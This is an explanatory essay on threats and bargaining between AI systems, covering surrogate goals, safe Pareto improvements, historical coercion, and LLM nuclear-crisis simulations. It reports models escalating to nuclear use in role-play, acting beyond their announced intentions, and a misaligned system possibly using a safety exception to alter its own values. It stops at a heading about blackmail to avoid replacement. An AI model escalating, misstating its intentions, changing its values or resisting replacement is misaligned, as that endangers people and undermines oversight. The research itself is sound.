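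Refusal also deters only coercers who learn of it before they commit to a threat. Whoever commits first can leave a rival with no better option than giving in, so each side wants to commit early, before it has thought carefully about what others might do. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo called this a "commitment race" in a 2019 essay. An agent that thinks further may discover that its rival has already committed and that yielding is now its best option, so it has a reason to commit without checking. Kokotajlo feared that AI systems able to modify themselves could get caught in such a race and make disastrous commitments. Openness may not help. According to *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, systems that can read each other's decision procedures may find aggressive commitments more attractive.

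An updateless agent may not escape the race to commit first. In his research agenda on safe Pareto improvements, DiGiovanni treats resolving to follow updateless decision theory as itself a commitment. If an updateless coercer has a policy of punishing refusals and its target has resolved never to yield, the coercer carries out the threat.

### Bargaining over what is fair

Some hard demands aren't extortion, and an agent that refused all unfair offers would lose many good deals. In 2013 Yudkowsky proposed that agents with different ideas of fairness accept an unfair deal only if its terms leave the other side slightly worse off than a fair deal would.

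Suppose two systems have 100 units to divide and get nothing if they fail to agree. One considers an even split fair, and the other proposes to keep 60. The first can follow the rule by accepting with 83% probability. The proposer then expects 49.8 units, slightly less than the 50 from an even split, and the first system expects 33.2 units instead of the nothing it would get by refusing. If the proposer asks for 80, the first system accepts with only 62% probability, so the proposer expects 49.6. A proposer that just wants as much as it can get therefore does best by asking for 50. Systems that honestly disagree about what is fair still reach a deal most of the time.

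The fair concession to extortion is nothing, so the target may give in only if it does so too rarely for the coercer to profit. If a coercer gains 30 units when the target gives in and loses 10 by punishing a refusal, the target can give in up to 25% of the time. If the coercer demands 25 units and loses only 1 by punishing, it profits whenever the target gives in more than one time in 26. Threats to create suffering have high leverage, so the target can almost never give in to them. The rule also doesn't protect the victims when a coercer misjudges the target or has already committed itself to the threat.

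### Surrogate goals

A target that expects some threats anyway can try to make them harmless, for example with Baumann's surrogate goals. These can be illustrated with the private-loss game, in which the coercer demands 45 units and loses 10 if it punishes a refusal.

1. The target's designers choose something harmless that would take the coercer as many resources as creating suffering. The coercer might, for instance, spend 10 units on making a useless metal sphere.
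2. Before any dispute begins, they change the AI so that it minds the sphere exactly as much as the suffering, and they let others verify the change.
3. A coercer threatens to make the sphere. It still demands 45 units, and the AI still pays 55% of the time.
4. If the AI refuses, the coercer makes the sphere. It loses 10 units and nobody suffers.

The table compares this with a policy of never paying.

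| Target's policy | Average payment | Chance that victims suffer | Target's average loss from suffering | Coercer's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pays if its loss would exceed the demand | 24.75 | 45% | 10.1 | 20.25 |
| The same, with a surrogate goal | 24.75 | None | 0 | 20.25 |
| Never pays, and the coercer knows in time | 0 | None | 0 | 0 |
| Never pays, but the coercer has already committed | 0 | 100% | 50 | −10 |

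If the target weighs its payments and the suffering together, never paying is better than adopting a surrogate goal as long as refusal fails less than about half the time. Someone who cares only about the victims should prefer the surrogate goal unless refusal always works. The coercer also has less reason to resist a surrogate goal than a commitment never to give in, because it still gains as much as before. Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) count this as an advantage of surrogate goals in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*.

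A surrogate goal does not stop extortion. Baumann acknowledges that the target may still hand over resources, and that a malicious agent could use them to become more powerful. He suggests combining surrogate goals with other measures against extortion.

The new goal has to be about the right strength. If the AI minds the sphere and the suffering equally and each takes 10 units, the coercer has no reason to prefer the sphere. If the designers chose a sphere that takes only 9 units, the coercer would switch to it, raise its demand slightly to 45.5, and expect to gain about 20.7 units. If the AI minded the sphere too little, coercers would go back to threatening suffering, and if it minded the sphere far too much, they could demand more than before.

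Designers may not know enough to find this balance. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* names private information as a main obstacle, since only the coercer may know how much it would lose by carrying out each threat. Sadists are especially hard to deflect. If a sadist's enjoyment cuts its loss from creating suffering to 4 units, it will prefer creating suffering to making any sphere that takes more than 4 units.

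### From simulated wars to safe Pareto improvements

Simulated conflict applies the same idea to wars. Suppose two systems dispute 100 units. A war would destroy 40 units and leave 60 to the winner, and the first system has a 70% chance of winning. The two agree to bargain as they otherwise would. If they fail to settle, they simulate the war, and the loser of the simulation hands over all 100 units. The first system then expects 70 units instead of 42, and the second expects 30 instead of 18. The winner gets more than a real war would have left, and the loser is no worse off. DiGiovanni mentions single combat between champions as a historical precedent, though he warns that the comparison has limits.

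The two systems could also hold a lottery with the same odds as a simulated war, which would avoid creating simulated soldiers who might suffer. But they would first have to agree on the odds, and they may have failed to settle because they disagreed about who would win.

Both proposals are safe Pareto improvements, a concept that Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced in 2022. They considered people who hand a negotiation over to representatives without knowing how the representatives will behave. To judge an ordinary agreement, the parties must compare it with what would have happened otherwise, and they may disagree about that. A safe Pareto improvement replaces the negotiation with another of the same structure, in which every possible outcome is at least as good for everyone as the corresponding outcome in the original. Oesterheld and Conitzer assumed that representatives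 never take an action that is worse than another whatever their opponents do, and that they play two games with the same structure in the same way.

*Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) gives the example of two countries that dispute a newly ice-free seaway. Each can assert its claim with a diplomatic announcement or with its navy.

| What the countries choose | Original payoffs | Payoffs under the agreement |
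|---|---|---|
| Both announce | 2 and 2 | 3.2 and 3.2 |
| One sends its navy, the other announces | 5 and 0 | 5 and 2 |
| Both send their navies | −10 and −10 | −4 and −4 |

If each country expects to be the one that gets 5, no single settlement will satisfy both, because they can get at most 3.5 each on average. Under the agreement, each country writes down "navy" or "announce", and they reveal their choices at the same time. They have promised in advance what to do for each combination of choices. If only one has written "navy", for example, they draw lots between two ways of dividing the seaway, with odds that favour that country. Every original payoff v becomes 0.6v + 2, so the countries face the same strategic choice as before, and neither does worse than it would have done with the same choices and no agreement.

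The agreement does not abolish war, since the countries still fight half the time if both write "navy". It also has to keep writing "navy" risky, because otherwise each country would be more inclined to do it. "Safe" means only that nobody does worse than before, so a safe Pareto improvement can still leave a great deal of harm in place.

Observers can check whether the countries kept their promises. A surrogate goal is harder to verify, because others must be able to see what the AI actually values. Sauerberg and Oesterheld doubt that such transparency is possible when people make the decisions in their heads.

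Players can do more when they can make and receive payments. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) describes a game of chicken in which the two players sell an outsider a contract that pays 24 units if both choose to dare. They write down their choices as the countries did, but if both write "dare", they avoid the crash and use the savings to pay the outsider. If each dares one time in six, both dare one time in 36, so the contract is worth 24/36, or two-thirds of a unit. The players share this price, which raises their combined expected payoff from 5⅓ to the maximum of 6. This would be less useful to two AI systems that controlled everything within reach, since they would have no outsider to sell to.

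Sauerberg and Oesterheld also generated 50,000 random two-player games of each size from three to nine actions per player. Safe improvements based on written choices became much more common and much larger when players could pay each other, but payments tended to make it harder to agree on which improvement to use. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria*, a 2025 paper, extends the approach to outsiders who must decide which of two games other people will play. A regulator could in principle use it to compare rules for AI negotiations without predicting how the systems would bargain.

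### When would each side agree?

An agent might reject an improvement that would benefit everyone because it fears that others will bargain harder once conflict is less damaging. In the earlier dispute, a clash left both systems with nothing, so locking in a 60% demand was worthwhile if the chance that the rival had done the same was below 20%. If simulated conflict gave each of them 30% on average, locking in would be worthwhile whenever that chance was below 50%. Less damaging conflict could therefore lead to more clashes, and those clashes would still be real wars if one side had not joined the agreement.

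DiGiovanni considers two conditions that would prevent this. Under "participation independence", an agent makes the same demands it would have made if its counterpart had not taken part. Under "foreknowledge independence", it makes the same demands it would have made if it had known beforehand that the counterpart would not take part. An agent that demands 60% from everyone meets the first condition, but fails the second if it would have demanded only 50% had it known the counterpart would stay out. Researchers have not settled which condition counterparts would insist on.

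Agents also have to choose the same improvement, or they will have a new dispute. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) gives the example of two AI assistants arranging a meeting for their owners. Three time slots are worth 3, 1 and 1 to one owner, and 1, 3 and 1 to the other. If the assistants insist on different slots, the owners don't meet and both get nothing.

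The assistants are programs that can read each other's code. DiGiovanni and colleagues let them "renegotiate". Each program first works out what would happen if both made their usual demands. If the demands would clash and the other program is also set up to renegotiate, each looks up its preferred fallback, and they adopt it if the two match. Here both could fall back on the third slot.

DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, each player would always be willing to renegotiate at least to the point where it gets the lowest payoff it could receive in any efficient outcome. In the meeting example, that payoff is 1, the amount an owner gets by conceding completely. Offering this fallback is fairly safe because a rival gains no more from it than from giving in, so the offer gives it no reason to be stubborn. The logic resembles Yudkowsky's rule for unfair offers.

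A guarantee of doing no worse than complete surrender would be valuable to an altruistic AI system. Handing over all its resources would be bad by its values, but an astronomical number of tormented minds would be far worse. With the guarantee, no coercer would carry out a threat against it to create those minds.

The proof assumes that the programs can read each other exactly, and that each can verify how the other would have acted in different circumstances. It also assumes that players commit simultaneously, although DiGiovanni reports unpublished work suggesting this may not be essential. The most doubtful assumption may be that no player expects rivals to punish a willingness to renegotiate. DiGiovanni now notes that a rival could follow a crude rule, such as bargaining harder against anyone who uses safe improvements at all. He adds that one of the published algorithms needs revision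 because it offers its fallback unconditionally, which invites exploitation.

### Surrogate goals in language models

Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models could adopt a surrogate goal of preventing people from burning money. They wrote 101 scenarios with the help of GPT-4, each with two versions of a threat. In one, a fraudulent company threatens to spend money spreading damaging rumours about a restaurant owner unless he buys a listing in its directory. In the other, it threatens to burn the same amount of its own money. A model with the right surrogate goal should be equally likely to give in to either threat.

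The simplest method explained surrogate goals in the prompt. Another fine-tuned the model on examples. A third split the task into separate prompts. The model first decided whether it faced a threat to burn money, then translated any such threat into an ordinary one, and finally responded to the translation without seeing any mention of surrogate goals. The fourth method also fine-tuned the model for the translation step. The researchers sampled 20 answers per scenario to estimate how often models gave in.

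Fine-tuning best matched the models' responses to the two kinds of threat. The separate prompts did almost as well, and the simple prompt did much worse. The researchers then tested 1,216 situations in which money might burn without any threat, such as a house fire, to see whether the models had become more likely to protect banknotes in general. The separate prompts changed the models' choices by at most about 1% to 5%, compared with about 9% for fine-tuning. The simple prompt changed them by slightly more than 5% when the models reasoned step by step and by over 10% when they did not.

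These results suggest that a model can be given a narrow surrogate goal, but the models date from 2023 and 2024. GPT-3.5 refused to translate threats so often that only 55 scenarios were usable for one comparison. Before the researchers adjusted the prompts, some models never gave in to any threat. Even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones. The experiment looked only at targets with two possible answers, and it did not test whether a coercer would believe in the surrogate goal and direct threats at it. The surrogate goal can't protect anyone unless the coercer does both.

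### Used by default, or locked out?

In an agenda CLR published in April 2026, DiGiovanni concedes that AI systems advanced enough to cause a catastrophe will likely use safe Pareto improvements by default. This weakens CLR's older claim about the importance of threats. If systems used these improvements in 90% of disputes, and each use removed all the suffering from that dispute, only a tenth of the expected suffering from executed threats might remain.

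More harm would remain if the exceptions were also the most dangerous disputes. Suppose systems that commit hastily are involved in 10% of disputes but would cause half of all executed threats. If they are also the only systems that fail to use safe improvements, half of the suffering remains. DiGiovanni's main concern is similarly that AI systems, or the humans directing them, might make crude early commitments that rule out better arrangements later. They might also remove other parties' reasons to take part, for instance by adopting surrogate goals only after making their demands. A conflict could also break out before anyone had put a safe improvement in place.

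Even sensible safety rules could prevent an AI from adopting a surrogate goal. Developers might forbid it to change its values without human approval, and a war might then kill everyone who could give that approval. DiGiovanni suggests an exception that would let the AI adopt a surrogate goal when it cannot reach any human. This exception might also give a misaligned system an excuse to change its values, though DiGiovanni thinks the added risk would be minimal.

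Nobody has good evidence about how likely such mistakes are. DiGiovanni finds that current models mostly reason poorly about safe improvements, even with plenty of background material, but future systems powerful enough to start a cosmic conflict would probably reason much better. *Evals for "SPI-incompatible" behavior and reasoning* (DiGiovanni, 2026) describes how to test whether models endorse commitments that would unwisely rule out safe improvements. The Center on Long-Term Risk has begun such tests, but its *Summer Update 2026* reports that a shortage of researchers is holding the work back.

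## What punishment and hostage-taking in human warfare show

Schelling distinguished "brute force", in which an army takes what it wants by defeating whoever is in the way, from "coercion", in which it hurts people until somebody hands it over. In his example from the American wars against the Comanches, hunting them down to exterminate them was brute force, while raiding their villages to make them behave was coercion. The victims might have suffered equally either way, but only the raids were meant to influence the survivors.

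Hostage-taking is the purest case of using harm as a threat, because hurting hostages gains nothing directly. In the history Schelling relies on, Genghis Khan at first killed the peoples he defeated, but later drove captives, including women, children and old men, ahead of his army so that they would die first if a town resisted.

A coercer needs the target's cooperation. The target therefore has to know what the coercer wants and believe that complying will stop the pain, since someone who expects to die whatever he does has no reason to give in.

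The political scientist Robert Pape (1996), in *Bombing to Win*, divides coercion further, mainly into punishment and denial. He writes the value of resisting as

R = B × p(B) − C × p(C),

where B is what the target could keep or win by fighting on, p(B) is its chance of succeeding, C is the harm it might suffer and p(C) is the chance of suffering it. The target should give in when R falls below zero. Punishment raises C by hurting civilians, and denial lowers p(B) by wrecking the target's means of resisting. A threat to create suffering minds is pure punishment, since it leaves the target's defences untouched.

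### Bombing civilians to change a government's mind

Air campaigns are useful for comparing punishment with denial, because an attacker's choice of targets usually reveals its strategy. Pape examined 33 campaigns between 1917 and 1991, a few of which never got beyond threats. He split them into 40 cases, since a target's situation sometimes changed partway through, and counted a case as a success if the target met the coercer's demands before its final defeat. He also rated how vulnerable the target's civilians and its forces were. He rated civilian vulnerability as high if at least 1% of the population might die despite the best precautions, as in 16 of the 40 cases.

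| Target | Coercer's successes, all cases | Without the four nuclear cases |
|---|---|---|
| Civilians highly vulnerable | 8 of 16 (50%) | 4 of 12 (33%) |
| Civilians less vulnerable | 8 of 24 (33%) | 8 of 24 (33%) |
| Forces highly vulnerable | 14 of 17 (82%) | 12 of 15 (80%) |
| Forces less vulnerable | 2 of 23 (9%) | 0 of 21 (0%) |

In the conventional cases, coercers did no better when civilians were highly vulnerable than when they were not, and they never succeeded unless the target's forces were highly vulnerable.

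American bombing of North Vietnam failed from 1965 to 1968 but had modest success in 1972, although it killed fewer civilians the second time. Pape attributes the difference to North Vietnam's switch from guerrilla warfare, which bombers could do little to stop, to a conventional invasion that depended on massed troops and supplies. In *Hammer and Anvil* (2022), he called punishment the most common strategy in strategic bombing and "rarely, if ever, effective". The one possible exception he allowed in a century was Kosovo in 1999, and even there he thought NATO's threat to invade better explained the outcome.

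*When Does Aerial Bombing Work?* (Horowitz and Reiter, 2001) reached much the same conclusion from attempts at air coercion between 1917 and 1999. It counted 19 successes in 53 cases, or 36%, as quoted in The Dish's *How Effective Is Air Power?* (2013). When it analysed several factors together, military vulnerability made success more likely and civilian vulnerability had no effect. Coercers also succeeded less often when they demanded a change of leadership. The two studies cover many of the same campaigns, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

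Critics have mostly attacked Pape's categories, which scholars often found too mechanistic, according to a survey of the debate in War on the Rocks. A single attack can be both denial and punishment, since bombing a railway can starve an army and a city at once. Air University's *Bombing to Win*, an essay on Pape's book, objects that Germany and Japan surrendered only after decisive defeats, so denial had not coerced them either. That objection weakens the evidence for denial but does not by itself show that punishment works better than Pape claimed.

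Punishment can hurt civilians as intended without making their government give in. VoxEU's *How Allied bombing and propaganda undermined German morale during WWII* describes a study that compared German towns on either side of the limit of American bombers' range. Both bomb tonnage and resistance to the Nazi regime dropped sharply beyond that limit, which suggests that bombing weakened loyalty, but the regime fought on. Schelling makes a similar point about London in 1940, where bombs terrified people but mostly gave Churchill a problem of efficiency. An AI system that cared about each victim would be easier to coerce than governments that accepted civilian deaths as part of war.

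### Terrorists and rebels

Terrorism is a closer parallel to threats against an altruist, since terrorists usually cannot defeat an army and have to rely on a government's concern for its people. Max Abrahms examined 28 groups that the US State Department had designated as terrorist organisations in his 2006 article *Why Terrorism Does Not Work*. The groups achieved 7% of their 42 policy aims, and those that attacked civilians more often than soldiers consistently failed. In a 2012 study of 125 campaigns by non-state groups, Abrahms again found that attacks on civilians won fewer concessions than attacks on military targets.

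His explanation is that people infer a group's aims from its actions. If a group blows up commuters, the public concludes that the group wants to destroy their society, so they see no point in giving it the province it says it wants. The group has then failed to convince them that complying would end the violence.

Other researchers find that violence against civilians does help armed groups gain concessions or a negotiated settlement. Pape argued in 2003 that six of the eleven suicide terrorism campaigns completed between 1980 and 2001 were followed by significant concessions. Wood's *Doing Well by Doing Bad* summarises two studies of African civil wars. In one, Wood and Jacob Kathman found that wars were more likely to end in a negotiated settlement when rebels killed many civilians, unless the killing approached thousands of people a month. In the other, Jakana Thomas found that governments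 were more likely to negotiate with rebels, and to make significant concessions to them, when the rebels used terrorism more often.

These results conflict less than they appear to. Most groups on Abrahms's list wanted much more than a place in negotiations, so a group could succeed by Thomas's measure and fail by Abrahms's. Wood also argues that massacres hurt governments because governments need to keep order, whereas rebels benefit from disorder. On that account, killing civilians is partly denial, since it destroys the control that the state is fighting to keep. Rebels who can kill on a large scale may also be stronger in other ways, which could win them concessions anyway. The African evidence is therefore a good reason to doubt that hurting civilians always backfires, but it is weaker evidence about threats that would only inflict pain.

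### Why coercers persist

Leaders keep trying punishment even though it so often fails. Pape thinks they do so because coercion seems to need little time and few resources, and because they forget past failures. In August 1990, advocates of strategic bombing successfully lobbied for air strikes on Iraq's power plants, partly because American defence planners did not remember that similar campaigns had failed in Korea and Vietnam.

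Brandsch (2020) argues in *Killing Civilians in Civil War* that indiscriminate violence is too common for mistakes to be the whole explanation. Alexander Downes gives two other reasons in *Desperate Times, Desperate Measures*. States stuck in long wars of attrition become desperate to win and to save their own soldiers' lives, and states that want to annex land may see its inhabitants as a threat to remove. Removing them is brute force, which works without changing anybody's mind.

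A desperate government can have reason to try a method that usually fails. Suppose it expects to lose 100,000 more soldiers by fighting on, and thinks that bombing enemy cities has a 10% chance of ending the war at once and a 90% chance of achieving nothing. The bombing would save 10,000 of its soldiers on average. If 2,000 aircrew would die in the bombing, the government still expects to lose 8,000 fewer of its own people, however many enemy civilians it kills.

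Revenge is another motive. Schelling describes how the Crusaders who took Jerusalem in 1099 slaughtered its people after a hard siege, and remarks that revenge is one of the few satisfactions in war. Attackers can also harm civilians without deciding what they want to achieve. In both world wars, supporters of naval blockades argued that hunger would break civilians' will and that shortages would weaken the enemy's army, and they did not have to choose between these aims.

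Law and democracy have been weak restraints on the deliberate killing of civilians in war. *Covenants Without the Sword* (Valentino, Huth and Croco, 2006) studied interstate wars from 1900 to 2003 and found no evidence that countries that had signed the Hague or Geneva Conventions deliberately killed fewer civilians. Long wars, wars of attrition and ambitious war aims all made such killing worse. In *Restraint or Propellant?*, Downes found that democracies were more likely than other states to kill over 50,000 noncombatants. His book *Targeting Civilians in War* suggests that democracies live up to their principles most easily when they can win quickly.

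According to The Wilson Quarterly's *Victims of War*, Downes estimates that war killed between 43 and 54 million noncombatants in the twentieth century. Many people die in wars from hunger and disease without anyone targeting them, so this figure does not measure deliberate punishment.

### The standing threat to cities

Nuclear weapons have made it possible to punish a country without first defeating its army. Schelling observes that in earlier wars between roughly equal powers, an army usually had to break through the enemy's lines before it could do much harm to the people behind them. A nuclear-armed state can destroy cities on the first day of a war, and may itself be destroyed however well its forces fight.

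Strategists distinguish countervalue targeting, which aims at cities and people, from counterforce targeting, which aims at military forces. In 1962 the US defence secretary, Robert McNamara, proposed striking Soviet forces first and sparing Soviet cities, which would give the Soviet Union a reason to spare American ones. Schelling pointed out that this made the cities hostages, since they were useful to the United States only while they were standing. McNamara later measured deterrence by the ability to kill a fifth to a quarter of the Soviet population and destroy half of Soviet industry. In guidance published in 2013, the United States said it would not intentionally target civilians, but strikes on military targets near cities could still kill millions.

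The United States destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in 1945, when Japan had no nuclear weapons with which to retaliate. No nuclear-armed state has launched a nuclear attack on another's cities since the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949. This is good evidence that threats of nuclear retaliation can stand for decades without being carried out, even though retaliating might not benefit the state that made the threat. In *The Art of Commitment*, Schelling compares this to a pedestrian who steps out in front of a truck. The pedestrian would be hurt more in a collision, but the driver stops as long as he believes the pedestrian won't.

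The 77 years without a nuclear attack on cities are weaker evidence that threateners would back down if defied. Nobody has launched a first strike on a nuclear power, so no government has had to choose between retaliating and admitting that its threat was empty. The period is also short. If the chance of such an attack were 3.8% every year, there would still be about a 5% chance of going 77 years without one.

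### Threats that leave no trace

The studies of bombing and terrorism mostly cover cases where violence began, but the most successful threats are never carried out. German troops did little damage to Denmark in the Second World War because the Danes submitted, and Schelling attributes their submission to the threat of violence.

Suppose coercers threaten 100 governments. Seventy give in immediately, and the coercers bomb the other thirty, nine of which give in later. A researcher who studied only the bombing campaigns would report a success rate of 30%, even though 79% of the threats worked. Pape includes some threats that succeeded without bombing, such as Germany's over Czechoslovakia in 1938, but he cannot include those that left no record.

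He also leaves out cases where the demands were minor or one side had a near monopoly of force. One example is Britain's bombing of the Quteibi tribe in Aden in 1934, to make its leaders pay a $500 fine and hand over men who had raided a caravan. Three people died, all while trying to take apart an unexploded bomb. These exclusions make sense for a study of serious wars between states, but they remove the cases where punishment might be expected to work best. A powerful AI system that made small demands of much weaker ones would be in a position more like Britain's in Aden than Germany's when it bombed London.

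Case selection can also make punishment look more effective than it is. Pape excludes very ambiguous threats, and admits that this may remove a disproportionate number of threats that nobody believed. We therefore can't use the record to estimate what share of all threats coercers carry out. It does show that they commonly carry them out once a dispute has become violent, and that they often continue the punishment even when it is failing.

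### Hostages for treaties and hostages for money

For much of history, rulers handed over relatives or nobles to guarantee that they would keep an agreement. Caesar held several hundred hostages from tribes he distrusted in Gaul, so that he could threaten the tribes without sending an army. Hostage-taking could make peace easier, because it let a weak or untrustworthy party make believable promises.

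Hostage-taking did not always work. In 1526 Francis I of France, then a prisoner of the emperor Charles V, won his freedom by promising to give up Burgundy and sending his two eldest sons to Spain in his place. He broke the promise once he was home. Charles kept the boys in harsh conditions but did not kill them, and released them in 1530 for an enormous ransom. Killing them would have destroyed their value to him as hostages. When hostages from Tarentum tried to escape in 212 BC, the Romans recaptured them and threw them from a cliff. Angry citizens of Tarentum then helped Hannibal take the city.

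Modern kidnappers are more like ordinary extortionists. The United States and Britain refuse to pay ransoms to terrorists, but several European governments have reportedly paid, often through intermediaries and while denying it.

The evidence on whether refusing concessions deters kidnappers is mixed. Patrick Brandt, Justin George and Todd Sandler (2016) compared groups of countries that differed in how often they made concessions. They estimated that kidnappers' successes in negotiations encouraged 64% to 87% more kidnappings between 2001 and 2013. In a 2017 report on more than 1,100 Western hostages, the American think tank New America found no clear sign that refusing protected a country's citizens from kidnapping. It did find that refusal endangered the hostages. Jihadist groups freed 81% of hostages from the European Union but only 25% of Americans.

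Both findings could be right. Kidnappers often seize whichever foreigner they can reach and learn the victim's nationality afterwards. A ransom from one government then encourages kidnapping in general, and a government that refuses to pay bears all the harm of its policy while other countries share the benefit. The gap in survival may also have other causes, since a group that hates the United States may value an American's death as propaganda. Refusal would probably deter kidnappers more if they could find out a victim's nationality in advance and knew that the victim's government never paid in secret. AI systems that could inspect each other's code might come closer to meeting these conditions than governments do.

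### Where the comparison with AI systems breaks down

Human coercers have usually found it hard to hurt people on a large scale. Germany built the V-2 rocket to terrorise Britain but, as Schelling notes, had no warhead terrible enough to be worth carrying. An AI system that created its own victims would not need to reach anyone else's territory. Pape argues that nuclear threats differ from conventional ones because the possible harm is greater than any state could accept, so even a small chance of it puts pressure on the target. The same may therefore be true of threats from such an AI system. All four of Pape's nuclear cases were successes, but the sample is very small and there are other possible explanations. Japan was already close to defeat in 1945, and Britain was also under heavy financial pressure from the United States in 1956. The people in danger in each case were also the target's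 own, rather than victims the coercer had created.

The damage done to a city is easy to verify. In 1847 American forces shelled Vera Cruz for 48 hours and refused to let women and children leave, and Schelling thinks the Mexican government had no doubt afterwards about what could happen to Mexico City. It is harder to confirm that a program is suffering. But AI systems might find it easier than people do to prove that they will stop once they get what they want. Human coercers struggle to prove this, which is why terrorists fail, according to Abrahms. If AI systems could prove it to each other, punishment might work better for them than it has for people. Coercers would then carry out a smaller share of their threats, but might make many more.

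People also have to be willing to hurt others. In *Coercion Theory* (2020), Tami Davis Biddle writes that military officers dislike the word "coercion" because it reminds them of blackmail. Schelling argues that the United States could have exterminated Japan's defenceless population in 1945 without nuclear weapons, but would have lacked the persistence to keep killing once the fury of war had passed. He worried that nuclear weapons could complete an extermination before anyone had time to reflect. Downes's findings about democracies suggest that revulsion does little to prevent atrocities in a desperate war, so it may matter more in ending them. An AI system might lack both the revulsion that makes people hesitate and the exhaustion that makes them stop, unless its designers had given it something similar.

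Human punishment also ends, because bombers run out of fuel, victims die, governments fall, and captors change their minds. Francis's sons came home after four years because Charles preferred a ransom to further revenge. An AI system that had bound itself to punish a treaty violation for as long as its hardware lasted could not accept a ransom unless it had left itself a way to stop.

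## What present AI systems show about threats and escalation

Researchers have used language models to study escalation, blackmail and retaliation. The models can play the same invented crisis many times, so researchers can test what changes the outcome, which they cannot do with a real crisis such as the Cuban Missile Crisis. Nearly all of this evidence comes from role-play, in which a model reads a description of a situation and writes what it would do.

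### Simulated nuclear crises

An early experiment put five language models in charge of invented countries that could trade, send messages, launch cyberattacks, invade or use nuclear weapons. Stanford HAI's *Escalation Risks LLMs Military Diplomatic Contexts* (2024) reports that all five escalated, sometimes suddenly. Peaceful actions were still more common than violent ones, as *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out. The model that escalated most was the only one not trained on human feedback (people's ratings of a model's answers), but with just one such model, that could be a coincidence.

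In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) set GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash against one another in 21 games. Each model led one of two nuclear-armed states that loosely resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. On every turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Nuclear-level actions had a 5% to 15% chance of being accidentally replaced with a more extreme action, and the simulation did not tell the opponent that the escalation was an accident.

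In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield. In 76%, at least one side threatened a strategic nuclear attack.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened strategic attack | Reached all-out nuclear war | Won without a deadline | Won with a deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
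| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

The wins don't include games each model played against itself. GPT-5.2 reached all-out war twice, both times because an accident made its choice more extreme. Gemini chose all-out war once.

Nuclear moves rarely made an opponent back down. Payne counted 268 of them, and the opponent de-escalated after only 25%, or 18% when the move involved using nuclear weapons. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even a minimal one. Credibility did not prevent escalation either. Two copies of Claude mostly believed each other's threats, but they reached nuclear use on the fourth turn and their game ended on the seventh. Two copies of GPT-5.2 also found each other credible, but they played all 40 turns without going beyond nuclear posturing. What each side was credibly committed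 to doing seems to have mattered more than credibility itself, though this compares only two games.

The rules encouraged much of this behaviour. On each turn, territory shifted towards whichever side had escalated more, and a large enough lead won the game. None of the victory conditions counted deaths. Two games ended with a nuclear strike that won outright on the final turn. A model that was about to lose therefore had little reason not to escalate, which may be enough to explain why GPT-5.2 was usually restrained but became aggressive when it faced a deadline. Payne suspects that training on human feedback had made GPT-5.2 restrained and that time pressure overrode this, but he cannot check how OpenAI trained it. The deadlines also came with particular scenarios, so something else in those scenarios could have caused the change.

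The games are also an imperfect test of threats. According to one of Payne's appendices, a model learned what its opponent had announced only on the following turn, after both had acted, so a target could not prevent an announced strike by giving in. Some threats, such as a final nuclear warning, were moves in their own right and did leave the target a turn to respond. But Claude's actions went further than its announcements in 70% of cases at middle levels of escalation and 60% at high levels, so an opponent could not be sure what complying would achieve.

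A much larger study found far less nuclear use. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, asked eight models to advise real nuclear-armed states in 76 crises written by experts. The models chose from five options, ranging from no escalation to nuclear use. The share of answers that recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons ranged from 8% for ERNIE 4.5 to 23% for GLM-4.7. Almost all of these were threats. Each model recommended nuclear use in less than 2% of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never recommended it.

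Part of the gap between the two studies arises because Payne counted games, while the larger study counted single answers. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, so the two players made about 31 decisions in total. If each decision had an independent 2% chance of being nuclear use, about 47% of games would include it at least once, which is still only half the share Payne found. The rules, the models and the pressure of a long crisis could all account for the rest. In the larger study, simply telling a model that its state's survival was at stake and mentioning a nuclear strike significantly raised the share of nuclear answers for only three of the eight models, by at most 8.3 percentage points.

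The models' answers were also unstable. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times with the options in random order, and all five answers agreed for only 43% of the escalation questions. In 24% of cases, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Models chose nuclear options in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. This difference may reflect the two countries' different nuclear doctrines rather than bias. The researchers did not ask people the same questions, so they could not tell whether the models are more aggressive than human advisers. Payne cites an earlier study of a US–China crisis in which models were significantly more aggressive than national-security experts.

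Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, warn that games between language models are evidence about language models, not about people. That matters less here, since the question is how AI systems would behave. Their explanation of the escalation matters more. Most of the classic books on nuclear strategy, including Schelling's, are about threats and resolve. Governments publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, and few authors have written about how to accept defeat. A model trained on this material may simply have learned how strategists write. If so, its escalation in a game is weak evidence of any aim of its own. But later systems will probably learn from many of the same texts, and the habit could still affect what a system does when it controls something real.

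The role a model plays also affects whether it gives in. In the surrogate-goal experiments by Oesterheld and colleagues, models playing ordinary people often gave in even to pointless threats, whereas the models playing national leaders in Payne's study never conceded anything.

### Blackmail to avoid replacement

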